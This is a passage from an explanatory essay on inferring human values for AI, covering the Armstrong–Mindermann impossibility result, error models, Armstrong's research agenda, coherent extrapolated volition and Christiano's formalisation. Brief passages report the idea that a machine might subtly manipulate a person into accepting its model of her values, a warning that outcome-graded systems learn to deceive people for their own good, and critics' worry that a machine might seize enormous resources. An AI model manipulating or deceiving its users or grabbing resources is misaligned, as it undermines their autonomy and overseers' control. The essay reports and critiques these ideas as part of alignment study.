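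The proof requires a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express these operations briefly. The result would fail in a language designed so that the single symbol 0 stands for the correct account of Maya. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

They also consider some obvious repairs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the reading that Maya wants nothing, because that program takes hardly longer to run than one that only reproduces her behaviour. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, since every degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a learner could then use one pair in some situations and another in the rest, which spreads the complexity across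 both halves.

Proposition 8 concerns the pair (−p, −R), which reverses the sign of both the planner and the reward function. The reversal takes only a short piece of code, and a second reversal restores the original, so neither pair's program can be much longer than the other's. If the learner gave the two pairs equal weight and considered nothing else, their rewards would cancel. Every action would have an expected reward of zero, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer keeping Maya's insurance to cancelling it. A ten-bit difference in length would favour the shorter pair by about 1,000 to 1, but which pair is shorter could depend on the programming language.

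Neither proposition proves that a sensible account of Maya is more complex than a degenerate one. If the sensible pair is the shortest, a simplicity prior gives it 2²⁰⁰ times the weight of a degenerate pair that is 200 bits longer. If the sensible pair is 10,000 bits longer than the degenerate pair, the prior gives the degenerate pair 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight. Armstrong and Mindermann believe the sensible pair is longer, but they present this as a conjecture and call their arguments for it mostly qualitative.

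One argument is that human bias is intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to include the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what is rational. Judgments vary between cultures and between individuals, and one person's can change with the order of the questions. So an account of Maya's mistakes would contain information about whoever was judging her, as well as about her behaviour. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating wants from errors and have not found one.

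### Would the same argument defeat physics?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this reasoning proves too much, since it would also imply that physicists should stop preferring simple theories, which few people would accept. Physicists also divide what they observe into two parts, the initial conditions of the universe and the laws that produce everything afterwards. They could instead start from an empty void and add a single "law" that the whole of history happens. This degenerate theory is hardly longer than the best real one, because it can use the real one to generate the history.

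Kokotajlo then hypothesised, consistently with Proposition 7, that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. Every degenerate pair must include some program that produces Maya's behaviour. If the shortest such program consists of her real planner and real reward function, then the degenerate pair contains the intended pair plus a wrapper, so it is slightly longer.

The arguments for the conjecture are much weaker under this hypothesis. Human biases are intricate, so the sensible pair must be long, but so must any program that reproduces Maya's behaviour. An explanation can contain more information than the thing it explains without being more complex. The failed search is also weak evidence, since physicists have not finished their own search either.

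Armstrong answered that physicists face a different task. They want to predict what happens, which corresponds to working out Maya's policy, and they could finish with unlimited data and computing power. But someone who could predict everything Maya does would still have to decide which of her actions were mistakes. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a similar point about the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict it. Finding preferences in order to satisfy them is a separate task, and success at prediction does not guarantee success at it.

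Kokotajlo disputed the contrast. Physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, for example if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. In the degenerate theory, the law produces the same history whatever the initial conditions, so posting the codes would have changed nothing. Physicists therefore need the right division into laws and conditions too.

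Rohin Shah agreed with part of this. He thought that a bare search for the simplest theory might well return physics useless for such questions. If it did work, he would expect this to be because the world really runs on simple laws that hold whatever the starting point. But he would be "astonished" to find that people have a reward function in their heads that they are trying to maximise. If they have no such function, there is little reason to expect the shortest program for Maya's behaviour to divide neatly into a planner and a reward function.

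Shah also argued that many divisions will have roughly the same complexity, so the correct one is unlikely to be the shortest. Kokotajlo objected that a twisted version of a good theory is usually the good theory plus a twist, which makes it longer. This answers most twisted theories fairly well but is less convincing against the reversed pair. A programmer can describe Maya as maximising rewards or as minimising costs, and neither needs an extra clause. A learner that used the second description and then treated the costs as rewards would infer the opposite of her values.

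Armstrong also argued from information. The sensible pair determines both Maya's behaviour and a complicated record of how far she falls short in each situation, so its shortest description must be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the point in dispute, because on his hypothesis the shortest program for her behaviour already contains the record of her errors. Armstrong granted that a simple route from behaviour to errors might exist, but took the fact that nobody has found one as evidence against it. That evidence is fairly weak, because a route can be simple to describe even if nobody can follow it. For example, nobody could carry out the very short instruction "Find the shortest program that produces Maya's behaviour, and read off its parts."

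So both propositions still stand if the language is reasonable, and the conjecture remains open. Kokotajlo did not believe the hypothesis he had defended, and suspected that simplicity was not enough. He expected better theories of the mind to divide a person into many components, leaving people to argue about which ones a machine should serve. The claim that the simplest explanation contains a person's values is also unproven. Even a learner that found the right division could get the sign wrong.

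### What background knowledge adds

Maya might say, "If I had any sense, I'd be at the gym." A commenter in the same discussion suggested that such remarks would rule out the degenerate pairs, since a person who wants nothing would have no reason to make them. Armstrong replied that a remark is one more piece of behaviour, and somebody has to decide whether it is sincere. Formally, everything Maya says is part of her policy, so a planner that ignores her wants can produce her remarks about the gym as easily as her absences from it. A learner can infer a lot from what she says, but only if it already expects people to mean most of what they say.

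Simplicity becomes more useful once background knowledge has removed the absurd readings. Kokotajlo gives the example of someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective causes. We can say that this person cares and add a separate excuse for each failing, or that they want other people to think they care. The second explanation is simpler, and many of us would accept it for that reason. Choosing between these two recognisably human motives is much easier than choosing among all possible reward functions.

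Some of the background knowledge may come from the world itself. Most details of a physical system make no difference far away. To predict how a gas will push on a piston, for example, we need its pressure, not the position of each molecule. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) sets out to test the idea that most of the high-level concepts people use are short summaries of this kind, so that many different learning systems would arrive at roughly the same ones. If the hypothesis is right, a machine might come to think in terms of debts, illnesses and brothers without anyone having to define them.

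*Convergence of abstractions* describes how this could help with alignment. If a system's model of the world already accurately represents human values, engineers could build a fairly simple optimiser that points to that representation as its goal. The page describes this as far from a sufficient plan for a safe superintelligence.

Wentworth presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that still needed tools to test it. Language models do use human concepts, but they learn from human text, which makes this weaker evidence for the hypothesis. A comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* points out that a system that has to predict the English caption under a picture has to understand the picture in terms of English concepts. It would learn those concepts whether or not they were natural.

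The main objection is that a system could share people's concepts without knowing their values. Wentworth's claim covers the things people care about, which he calls the *inputs* to human values. He later gave at least an 85% chance that these inputs are natural abstractions, but was less certain about the values themselves. According to the same comment, short summaries succeed in science except in the social sciences, and human values look more like the subject matter of the social sciences than that of physics. A concept like "tree" may depend mostly on trees, whereas "justice" probably depends a good deal on human instincts and history.

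Shared concepts do not rule out the reversed pair either, because R and −R use exactly the same concepts. An assistant could understand debt and brothers as well as Maya does and still not know whether she would rather go into debt or stop sending her brother $300 a month.

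## The view that people must supply assumptions about human error

Suppose the assistant had a table of what Maya would do after every possible sequence of events, including illnesses she will never have and conversations that will never take place. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano uses such a table to isolate what is difficult about learning values. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, given the whole table and unlimited computing power. The problem is "easy" only in that it leaves out the practical obstacles. Christiano considered it wide open, and very hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy world.

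With the table, a machine could imitate Maya perfectly, including throwing away a reminder for a medical check-up when she would. It could not improve on her choices without departing from the table. Engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but the table's predictions are already perfect, and they don't show which of Maya's actions a better-informed helper should change.

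What a machine infers that a person wants depends on its *error model*, an assumption about how and when the person's behaviour departs from what they want. The discarded reminders might count as forgetfulness under one error model and as a choice under another. Both fit the table exactly, but a machine using the first would book the check-up, while one using the second would stop the reminders. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

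Christiano doubts that anyone can simply write down a good model of human error. The usual models add random noise to otherwise sensible choices, but real decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. A principled method for working out what the brain is optimising might well answer "reproductive success", which is not what Maya wants help with. Simple error models have been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. Christiano expects them to fail for tasks with much wider consequences, such as designing a city or running a company.

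### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

If the planner can be anything, Maya's behaviour rules out no reward function. Supporters of this view therefore add normative assumptions that restrict the planner, the reward function or both. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about who is behaving irrationally and could not have learned this from observation alone.

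One possible assumption is that people are right when they judge, on reflection, that something they did was a mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still get their values wrong. If we trust the person's regret, we count the smoking as a mistake.

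Suppose Maya says that skipping her check-ups was a mistake, and the assistant had considered a lapse and a preference equally likely. If people say this 60% of the time after a lapse and 15% of the time after doing what they wanted, the probability of a lapse rises from 50% to 0.60/0.75, or 80%. But if Maya would say it equally often in either case, perhaps to please her doctor, the probability stays at 50%. The assistant can count how often she makes such remarks, but it can't count how often she makes them after a real lapse unless it already knows which acts were lapses.

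### Building in known biases

Psychologists have described some errors precisely enough to put into a model. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. *Hyperbolic discounting* reproduces this reversal. In a simple version, we divide each reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. Today's $100 counts in full and tomorrow's $110 as $55. When both rewards are 30 days further away, they count as about $3.23 and $3.44, so the person prefers the $110.

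Evans and colleagues wrote a program that allows for this bias and for false beliefs, and infers them together with the person's preferences. They tested it on short walks through a simulated neighbourhood. In one, Alice heads for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch is closer to her starting point, so someone who simply wanted doughnuts would have done better to go there. The program infers either that her choices are very random or that she preferred the cafe and did not foresee the temptation. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop, as someone who foresaw the temptation would. If a noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have been going there without knowing it was closed.

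In another test, an agent chose doughnuts on two trips and the cafe on one. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, while a model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% said the agent preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. Because the experiment used human judgement as its standard of success, it can show that a program shares people's assumptions about temptation, but not that those assumptions are correct. Evans and colleagues said that finding another standard was a priority for later work.

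Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model of limited planning to include slips, such as dropping a block, and temporary confusion about the goal, such as stacking letters to spell "paer" instead of "pear". In the maze with gems, the new model's inferences about the agent's goal correlated with those of 18 people at 0.87. When the agent locked itself away from the gem it wanted, a Boltzmann model's inferences shifted towards another gem that the agent could still reach, but the people's and the new model's did not. The simpler models did slightly better when the only mistakes were slips.

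### When the assumption is wrong

A woman walks to a cafe and finds that it has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew the opening hours may conclude that she made the trip because she likes walking. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans (2017) use this case in *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* to show how a wrong assumption about what someone knows can lead a learner to infer the wrong values. Similarly, a learner that doesn't allow for forgetting might conclude that someone who repeatedly resets a password wants to reset it.

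They also simulated a woman with nine days to write a paper. In their model, waiting makes the paper worth slightly less, so a rational person would write it on the first day or not at all. She waits until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumed rational choices plus random noise was very confident that she did not care about the paper. When she wrote it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she did not care. An assistant that used the first learner might have removed the paper from her calendar on day six.

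Long-term plans create another difficulty. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers they enjoy boredom predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that infers the goal but makes two small errors about the daily routine predicts only 98. If we choose between them by accuracy, we choose the first, which is wrong about what the person wants.

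Steinhardt and Evans consider the reply that how someone studies would reveal their goal, so a learner that understood the goal would also better predict the details of their behavior. They find this reasonable, but point out that language researchers had expected grammar-based models to predict text better than simple models of word sequences, and the simple models had predicted it better.

The available data also make long-term plans hard to see. Online services hold many short records of different people, and even their long records leave out most of what people do offline. Suppose Maya orders dinner on weeknights because she is studying for an accounting exam in June. Her bank statements show the dinners but not the exam, so an assistant could easily infer that she loves takeout and miss that she is making a temporary sacrifice to study.

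Even a list of what someone did can contain a normative assumption. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels the blow as an action treats it as evidence of the pilot's values, but a philosopher might not treat a reflex that way.

### Learning the biases from data

A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most of us would say the student underestimated the work. A learner whose only model of human error was hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so the student could write it again. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and tests whether a machine could learn a person's biases instead of relying on a researcher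 to choose them.

They simulated 12 kinds of agent moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned perfectly. The others had a bias (short-sightedness, overconfidence, underconfidence or hyperbolic discounting), random noise in their choices, or both. They used a neural network as the planner. Because it was differentiable, a program could calculate how a small change in the rewards would alter the predicted behaviour, and so work backwards from behaviour to rewards.

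Shah and colleagues knew that this could not work without assumptions. They assumed that each agent plans in the same way in similar environments, which they call a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. This still doesn't rule out the reading that the agent is trying to get as little reward as possible, so they added one of two further assumptions:

1. The learner knows the true rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 grids. It learns the planner from those and then infers the rewards in the other 1,000.
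2. The agent is close to optimal. The learner starts with a network trained to plan perfectly, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

The results include the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards. The last column gives the share of the perfect agent's moves that each method predicted in new grids with the same rewards but different wall positions.

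| Method | Reward, average of 12 agents | Reward, perfect agent | Moves predicted, perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network learns planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network starts near-optimal, then learns | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network learns without a near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
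| Exact calculation assumes near-perfect planning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But the network that learned without a near-optimal start recovered almost nothing of what the perfect agent wanted, even though it predicted that agent's moves best. The exact calculation recovered nearly all of what the agent wanted but predicted the fewest moves, since several moves are often equally good and therefore hard to predict. These results strongly support Christiano's claim that better prediction does not by itself lead to better values.

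Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. That holds for the perfect agent, where the exact planner was about ten points ahead. Over all 12 agents, however, the exact planner averaged lower than either learning method, and it recovered only 8.7% of the reward for an agent whose only fault was noise. Exact planning helped when the assumption about errors was roughly right. Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between flexible learning and known human biases. Better networks might close the gap with exact planning, but they would not remove the need for an assumption like near-optimality.

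### People who know the machine is watching

Maya might also behave differently because she wants to teach the assistant. Suppose she forwards only her gym bill. If she chose that bill as a lesson, she probably wants to keep everything she did not forward. If it happened to arrive that day, the assistant can infer very little from her not forwarding the others.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person *literal* if she just pursues her goal and *pedagogic* if she acts so as to reveal it. A literal machine assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic machine assumes that she is pedagogic. They prove that a pedagogic machine with a literal person never does better than a literal machine with a pedagogic person. The proof assumes that each machine responds in the best way to the kind of person it expects, and that a person's attempts to teach a literal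 machine do no harm. By the first assumption, a literal machine does at least as well with a literal person as a pedagogic machine would. By the second, the literal machine does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one.

They tested this on data from 60 people who had moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour could be safe or carry a penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some people played only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would study their moves. The literal machine inferred the rewards more accurately than the pedagogic machine even from the people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. This may be partly because only 70% of these would-be teachers fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulations, this mixture reduced the pedagogic machine's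 accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal machine, but it did not fully explain the result.

Milli and Dragan also prove that one model can predict people's behavior better than another but lead to worse inferences about their values. Their example can be restated in terms of dinners. Three people want to cook, of whom two cook every night and one cooks on some nights. Six people prefer delivered food, of whom four never cook and two cook on some nights. An accurate model predicts that a third of each group cooks on some nights, so a learner that gives both preferences equal prior weight can't tell which one such a person has. A less accurate model predicts that two-thirds of the delivery group cook on some nights, so the learner assigns a 67% probability that such a person prefers delivery. Two of the three people who cook on some nights do prefer it.

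The less accurate model does better here because its error offsets a bad prior. Delivery is twice as popular as cooking in this group, and the accurate model would also reach 67% if the learner knew that. The example shows only that a learner can't rely on an accurate model to correct its other assumptions, not that accuracy is harmful.

### Armstrong's research agenda

Stuart Armstrong responded to his impossibility result by looking for preferences inside the person rather than in their behaviour. His "Research Agenda v0.9" (2019) aims to build a utility function from a person's mental models at a particular time. The Future of Life Institute's podcast page *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The machine does most of the inference, but people have to supply the assumptions,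 definitions and method of combining preferences.

Armstrong starts with *partial preferences*. In a partial preference, a person imagines two situations that differ in one respect and prefers one of them, as in "I wish I were rich rather than poor". Two people could behave identically and have different mental models, so Theorem 1, which concerns only behaviour, does not apply. The agenda then proceeds roughly as follows:

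1. Identify the person's partial preferences and how strong they are. Short hypothetical questions can help, but long questioning may create preferences that the person did not have before.
2. Work out what the person's concepts refer to, by finding which features of the world vary with which features of their mental models.
3. Group similar preferences and extend them to new situations, giving less weight to extreme cases that the person can hardly imagine.
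4. Put the preferences on a common scale and add them together, so that conflicts lead to compromises.
5. Raise or lower their weights according to the person's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what to prefer, such as a wish to be more generous.
6. Take account of the person's views about the method itself, such as a wish for simple moral principles to count for more.
7. Check the result for disasters, using general standards that may not fit into the earlier steps.

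*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the calculation as starting with the highest level of preference and updating the procedure after each level. Suppose Maya's wish to support her brother has a weight of 3 and her wish to keep the $300 has a weight of 4. On these weights alone, her preferences favour stopping the payments. If she also wants to be more generous, and this raises the first weight by half to 4.5, her preferences favour continuing.

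Armstrong wants to construct a utility function for a person, though he does not claim that people have one in their heads. He wants one because he expects it to stay stable when a machine modifies itself, whereas a less orderly set of preferences might drift. The construction should remove factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy, the machine should promote their happiness and steer them away from that relationship. But the construction should not improve anyone's character, so a selfish person would get a selfish utility function.

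Armstrong gave the approach at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95% chance of producing some ideas that would be very useful elsewhere. A commenter doubted the step that extends preferences to new situations, because someone may value pleasant experiences without knowing how to tell whether an unfamiliar physical system is having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve this, but thought the difficulty was in the step that works out what concepts refer to.

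### Who chooses the assumptions?

On Sunday Maya buys vegetables, and on Monday she orders noodles. If we trust her considered judgement, we infer that she wants to eat the vegetables and that ordering noodles was a mistake. Someone who thinks that people plan mostly to impress themselves would infer the opposite. Choosing an error model is therefore itself a value judgement, and critics can reasonably ask why the designers should make it for her.

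Armstrong accepts that counting features of mental models as preferences is a value judgement. He calls it a normative assumption, which people choose and nothing in the universe forces on them. In his view, people construct the utility function, starting from a few arbitrary choices, and there may be no uniquely correct one to discover. He hopes the details will matter little, because almost everyone has strong preferences against outcomes such as total loneliness or the death of everyone, and any sensible method of combining preferences would respect them. This offers some protection against obvious disasters but much less help with Maya's insurance, where sensible people disagree about what she should do.

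Armstrong also expected people to resist a machine that announced what they really wanted. He suggested involving them in the construction, and even that a machine might subtly manipulate a person towards accepting the result if its designers were confident that it was safe. A commenter replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the machine less and rebel more. Manipulation would also undermine the assumption that we can trust a person's considered judgement, since the machine would have helped to produce that judgement.

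The objection applies to the alternatives too. A machine that treats everything Maya does as what she wants also relies on an assumption about her errors, that she makes none. Few people would object to assuming that others are usually fairly good at getting what they want, and in Shah and colleagues' grids this assumption raised the share of reward recovered from 2.6% to 86.4%. But it doesn't settle whether Maya's skipped check-ups were a mistake, since someone who is usually sensible could skip them by mistake or because she didn't want them.

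The designers could leave that question to Maya. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people which choices in a puzzle about risk were rational. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one of the answers. So a rule to trust Maya's considered judgement must also specify how long she should think and whose arguments she should hear first.

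## The view that values are what a person would want after reflection

Christiano's imaginary table of everything Maya would do includes conversations that will never take place. One row records what she would say about her insurance after a year of reading about hospital bills, and another what she would say after nursing an uninsured friend. People who hold the third view look for her values in rows like these. They want a machine to serve the wishes she would have if she knew more and had thought longer, because her present wishes rest partly on ignorance and haste.

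Sometimes this only means correcting a fact. If Maya pays for the gym because she wrongly thinks her employer refunds the fee, almost everyone would agree that she does not want the membership without the refund. Other corrections go further. She may send her brother money mainly to impress their mother, and would be ashamed if she noticed. She may believe both that nobody should run avoidable risks and that insurance is for old people. In these cases she would have to decide which of her attitudes should give way, not just learn a better route to something she already wants. On this view, what she would decide after careful thought settles what she values.

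### Ideal advisers

Philosophers worked on this idea long before anyone applied it to machines. Rosati (1995) uses the name "Ideal Advisor" for a family of theories that Henry Sidgwick suggested and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed. Roughly, something is good for a person if a fully informed version of that person would want it. In Railton's version, the informed self considers what it would want the *actual* self to want. Otherwise, a budgeting course would not count as good for Maya, because a Maya who knew everything about money would have no use for it. But the informed Maya might well want the actual Maya to take the course.

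In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis argued that valuing something means wanting to want it, and that our values are what we would value if we imagined the options as fully as possible. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith asked instead what we would want if we were fully rational, and he expected fully rational people to agree.

*Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post on this literature, relays the point that an ideal adviser's verdict is supposed to *make* something good for Maya. A doctor's diagnosis, by contrast, is evidence of an illness she would have whatever the doctor thought. On these theories, the right answer is whatever the correct method of reflection produces, so we can't test a method by checking how often it gets the right answer.

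### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, turned the idea into a proposed goal for a very powerful AI. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, although Fred has sincerely decided on it.

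The proposal is to find out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. Yudkowsky describes three ways in which the answer can be unreliable:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If Maya might or might not keep her gym membership, depending on chance events while she thinks about it, her volition has spread.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Maya's volition is muddled if she would resent paying for insurance and would also resent going without it.
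- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to her. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

He wanted all three to weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but he thought it was probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If spread and muddle grow too large, the machine should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

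Yudkowsky did not expect programmers to define volition correctly on the first attempt. Their definition is an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure meant mainly to work out what people would want to replace it with. It still has to be good enough to answer that question. By the time he published the essay, he doubted that his rules about influence belonged in the initial dynamic, because they might make a bad procedure too hard to replace.

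His proposal concerns humanity as a whole, so it has to deal with disagreement. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* limits the goal to what most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want in common. It reserves the goal for designers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals. A commenter in the discussion *CEV* objected that extrapolating further makes agreement harder to find, and suggested combining people's wishes before extrapolating. These difficulties disappear with a single principal, though Maya's own wishes can still conflict.

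### Christiano's formalisation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach *indirect normativity*. *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of stating them directly. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a goal mathematically precise. From the discussion *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, in which he answered critics, we can reconstruct the main steps:

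1. Collect detailed data about one person's brain, and define the person as the model that a brute-force search would find to explain the data.
2. Specify an imaginary setting in which this simulated person has a computer of unlimited power.
3. Let the person think for as long as they like. They can make their surroundings pleasant, create copies of themselves or other people to work with, and study any question.
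4. Define U, the quantity that the machine must maximise, by whatever the person finally outputs.
5. Have the machine maximise U from the beginning, using its best estimate of what the output would be.

The output could be a utility function, but Christiano thought it would more likely be a single number that the machine tries to maximize. The number can depend on what the machine does because the person inside the calculation can simulate the machine and score its behavior.

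The machine can estimate the result of the deliberation without running all of it, just as we can bet on the result of a long calculation that nobody has finished. It can weigh each possible result by its probability, as the assistant did with its two hypotheses about how much Maya cares about insurance.

This design avoids one difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. The machine doesn't have to split Maya's behaviour into wants and errors, because the simulated Maya does that herself and reports the result. Designers still need the normative assumption that her report after such a process defines what she wants.

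Christiano claimed only that the formalisation was the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

Critics in the discussion objected that a machine might take over enormous resources to work out what U is, and that it needs some idea of U before the deliberation is finished. Christiano argued that a machine able to reason as well as we can would know that U forbids torture, since we know it. A commenter asked him to imagine that the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code that nobody can turn back into the original. We would still expect U to forbid torture, but the machine could not deduce this from the definition. It would have to learn it from the world,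 perhaps by watching people or asking them.

The simulated person might also go wrong. Another commenter imagined spending decades in a box to answer one moral question, and giving the wrong answer out of boredom or spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably begin by creating a pleasant place to work and some company. But these first choices would influence all the later ones. For example, someone might invent an attractive companion and put off the work forever. Christiano also pointed out that a person who realised they were in a hypothetical situation might change their mind about whether hypothetical people matter.

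### Two fair courses of advice

Someone still has to decide what the simulated Maya studies, in what order, with whose help, and when she has thought enough. Suppose the assistant compares two month-long courses of advice that contain the same true material and come from honest advisers with nothing to gain.

The first course begins with statistics. Maya learns that insurance raises her chance of avoiding serious medical debt this year from 96% to 99%. She practises thinking about risks of this size and comes to distrust decisions based on vivid stories. Later she meets a man who lost his home to hospital bills. She is sorry for him but sees him as one of the unlucky few she has already taken into account. When she learns what her brother does with her $300, she decides to keep paying it.

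In the second course, she meets the man first. After a week with him, she resolves never to risk a loss she could not recover from. By the time she sees the statistics, 3 in 100 seems frighteningly high to her. She looks at her brother's finances last, when she mainly wants to protect her own, and halves his money.

| Monthly spending | Now | Statistics first | Man in debt first |
|---|---|---|---|
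| Rent | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Health insurance | $450 | $0 | $450 |
| Groceries | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Restaurants and delivery | $350 | $350 | $150 |
| Brother | $300 | $300 | $150 |
| Transport | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Gym | $60 | $60 | $0 |
| Streaming | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| Total | $3,300 | $2,850 | $2,850 |

Both Mayas save $450 a month, and they agree about every fact but disagree about how bad it would be to fall into debt. If insurance does nothing except prevent that debt, it is worth its $5,400 a year only if avoiding the debt is worth more than $5,400 ÷ 0.03, or $180,000. Say the first Maya values avoiding debt at $120,000, which makes the insurance worth $3,600 to her, and the second values it at $300,000, which makes the insurance worth $9,000. Each is choosing sensibly by her own standards.

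A rule against deception would exclude some courses of advice, but neither of Maya's, because her advisers told her the truth in both. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would forbid even useful lies. They warn that a system graded only on outcomes will learn to deceive people for their own good, for example by overstating a treatment's benefits so that patients stick to it. Asking each Maya how she feels about her course would not help us choose between them either, because both are satisfied. The first is glad that she understood the odds before anyone upset her, and the second that she understood what debt is like before anyone reduced it to a percentage. Brainwashing could produce the same satisfaction, so a person's approval of the procedure that shaped her is weak evidence in its favor.

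How the information is presented matters as well as its order. Loeb (1995) discusses this as a problem for Brandt's theory, and argues that all such theories fail because of their causal approach. They ask what a person would come to want after receiving the information, but we can change someone's desires without improving them. He concludes that philosophers should abandon the approach.

The example assumes that the order of advice has a lasting effect. Perhaps the effect would fade, and the two Mayas would agree after ten more years of thought. Psychologists who think that people construct many preferences at the moment of choice would be less hopeful. In either case, the designers cannot avoid the question by giving her "all" the information, because she has to receive it in some order and form.

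### Can one adviser judge every life?

An ideal adviser comparing a quiet life in a village with life in a capital city needs to know what each is like. A written description may not be enough. The adviser could live both lives in turn, but the first would affect how the second felt. After ten years in the capital, someone may find the village dull in a way that a lifelong villager never would. Erasing the adviser's memory between the two lives only postpones the problem, since the adviser must eventually remember both to compare them.

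Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel objects that the limits these theories remove play a fundamental part in how we value things. Maya's affection for her brother, for instance, may depend on having only a few people to care about and not much money to give. An adviser without those limits might not understand why the $300 matters so much to her, even if they understood everything else about it.

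The best reply is to consult many imperfect advisers instead of seeking one perfect one, and to act only where they agree. Almost any reasonable course of reflection would leave Maya wanting somewhere to live, and neither of the two budgets cuts her rent, groceries or transport. But the first Maya cuts only the insurance, while the second cuts everything except the insurance and the essentials. They don't agree on any cut, so an assistant that waited for agreement would save her no money.

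The assistant could act on less than unanimous agreement. Suppose it considers 100 fair courses of advice, and Maya would cancel the streaming services after 96 of them but drop the insurance after only 55. If the assistant requires at least 90% agreement, it would cancel the streaming services, saving her $40 a month, and leave the insurance alone. This rule is better at preventing disasters than at doing what she asked. The percentages also depend on which courses the assistant counts as fair, so the original question remains, but a few questionable courses among a hundred would do less damage than one bad choice of adviser.

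### Would Maya have to listen?

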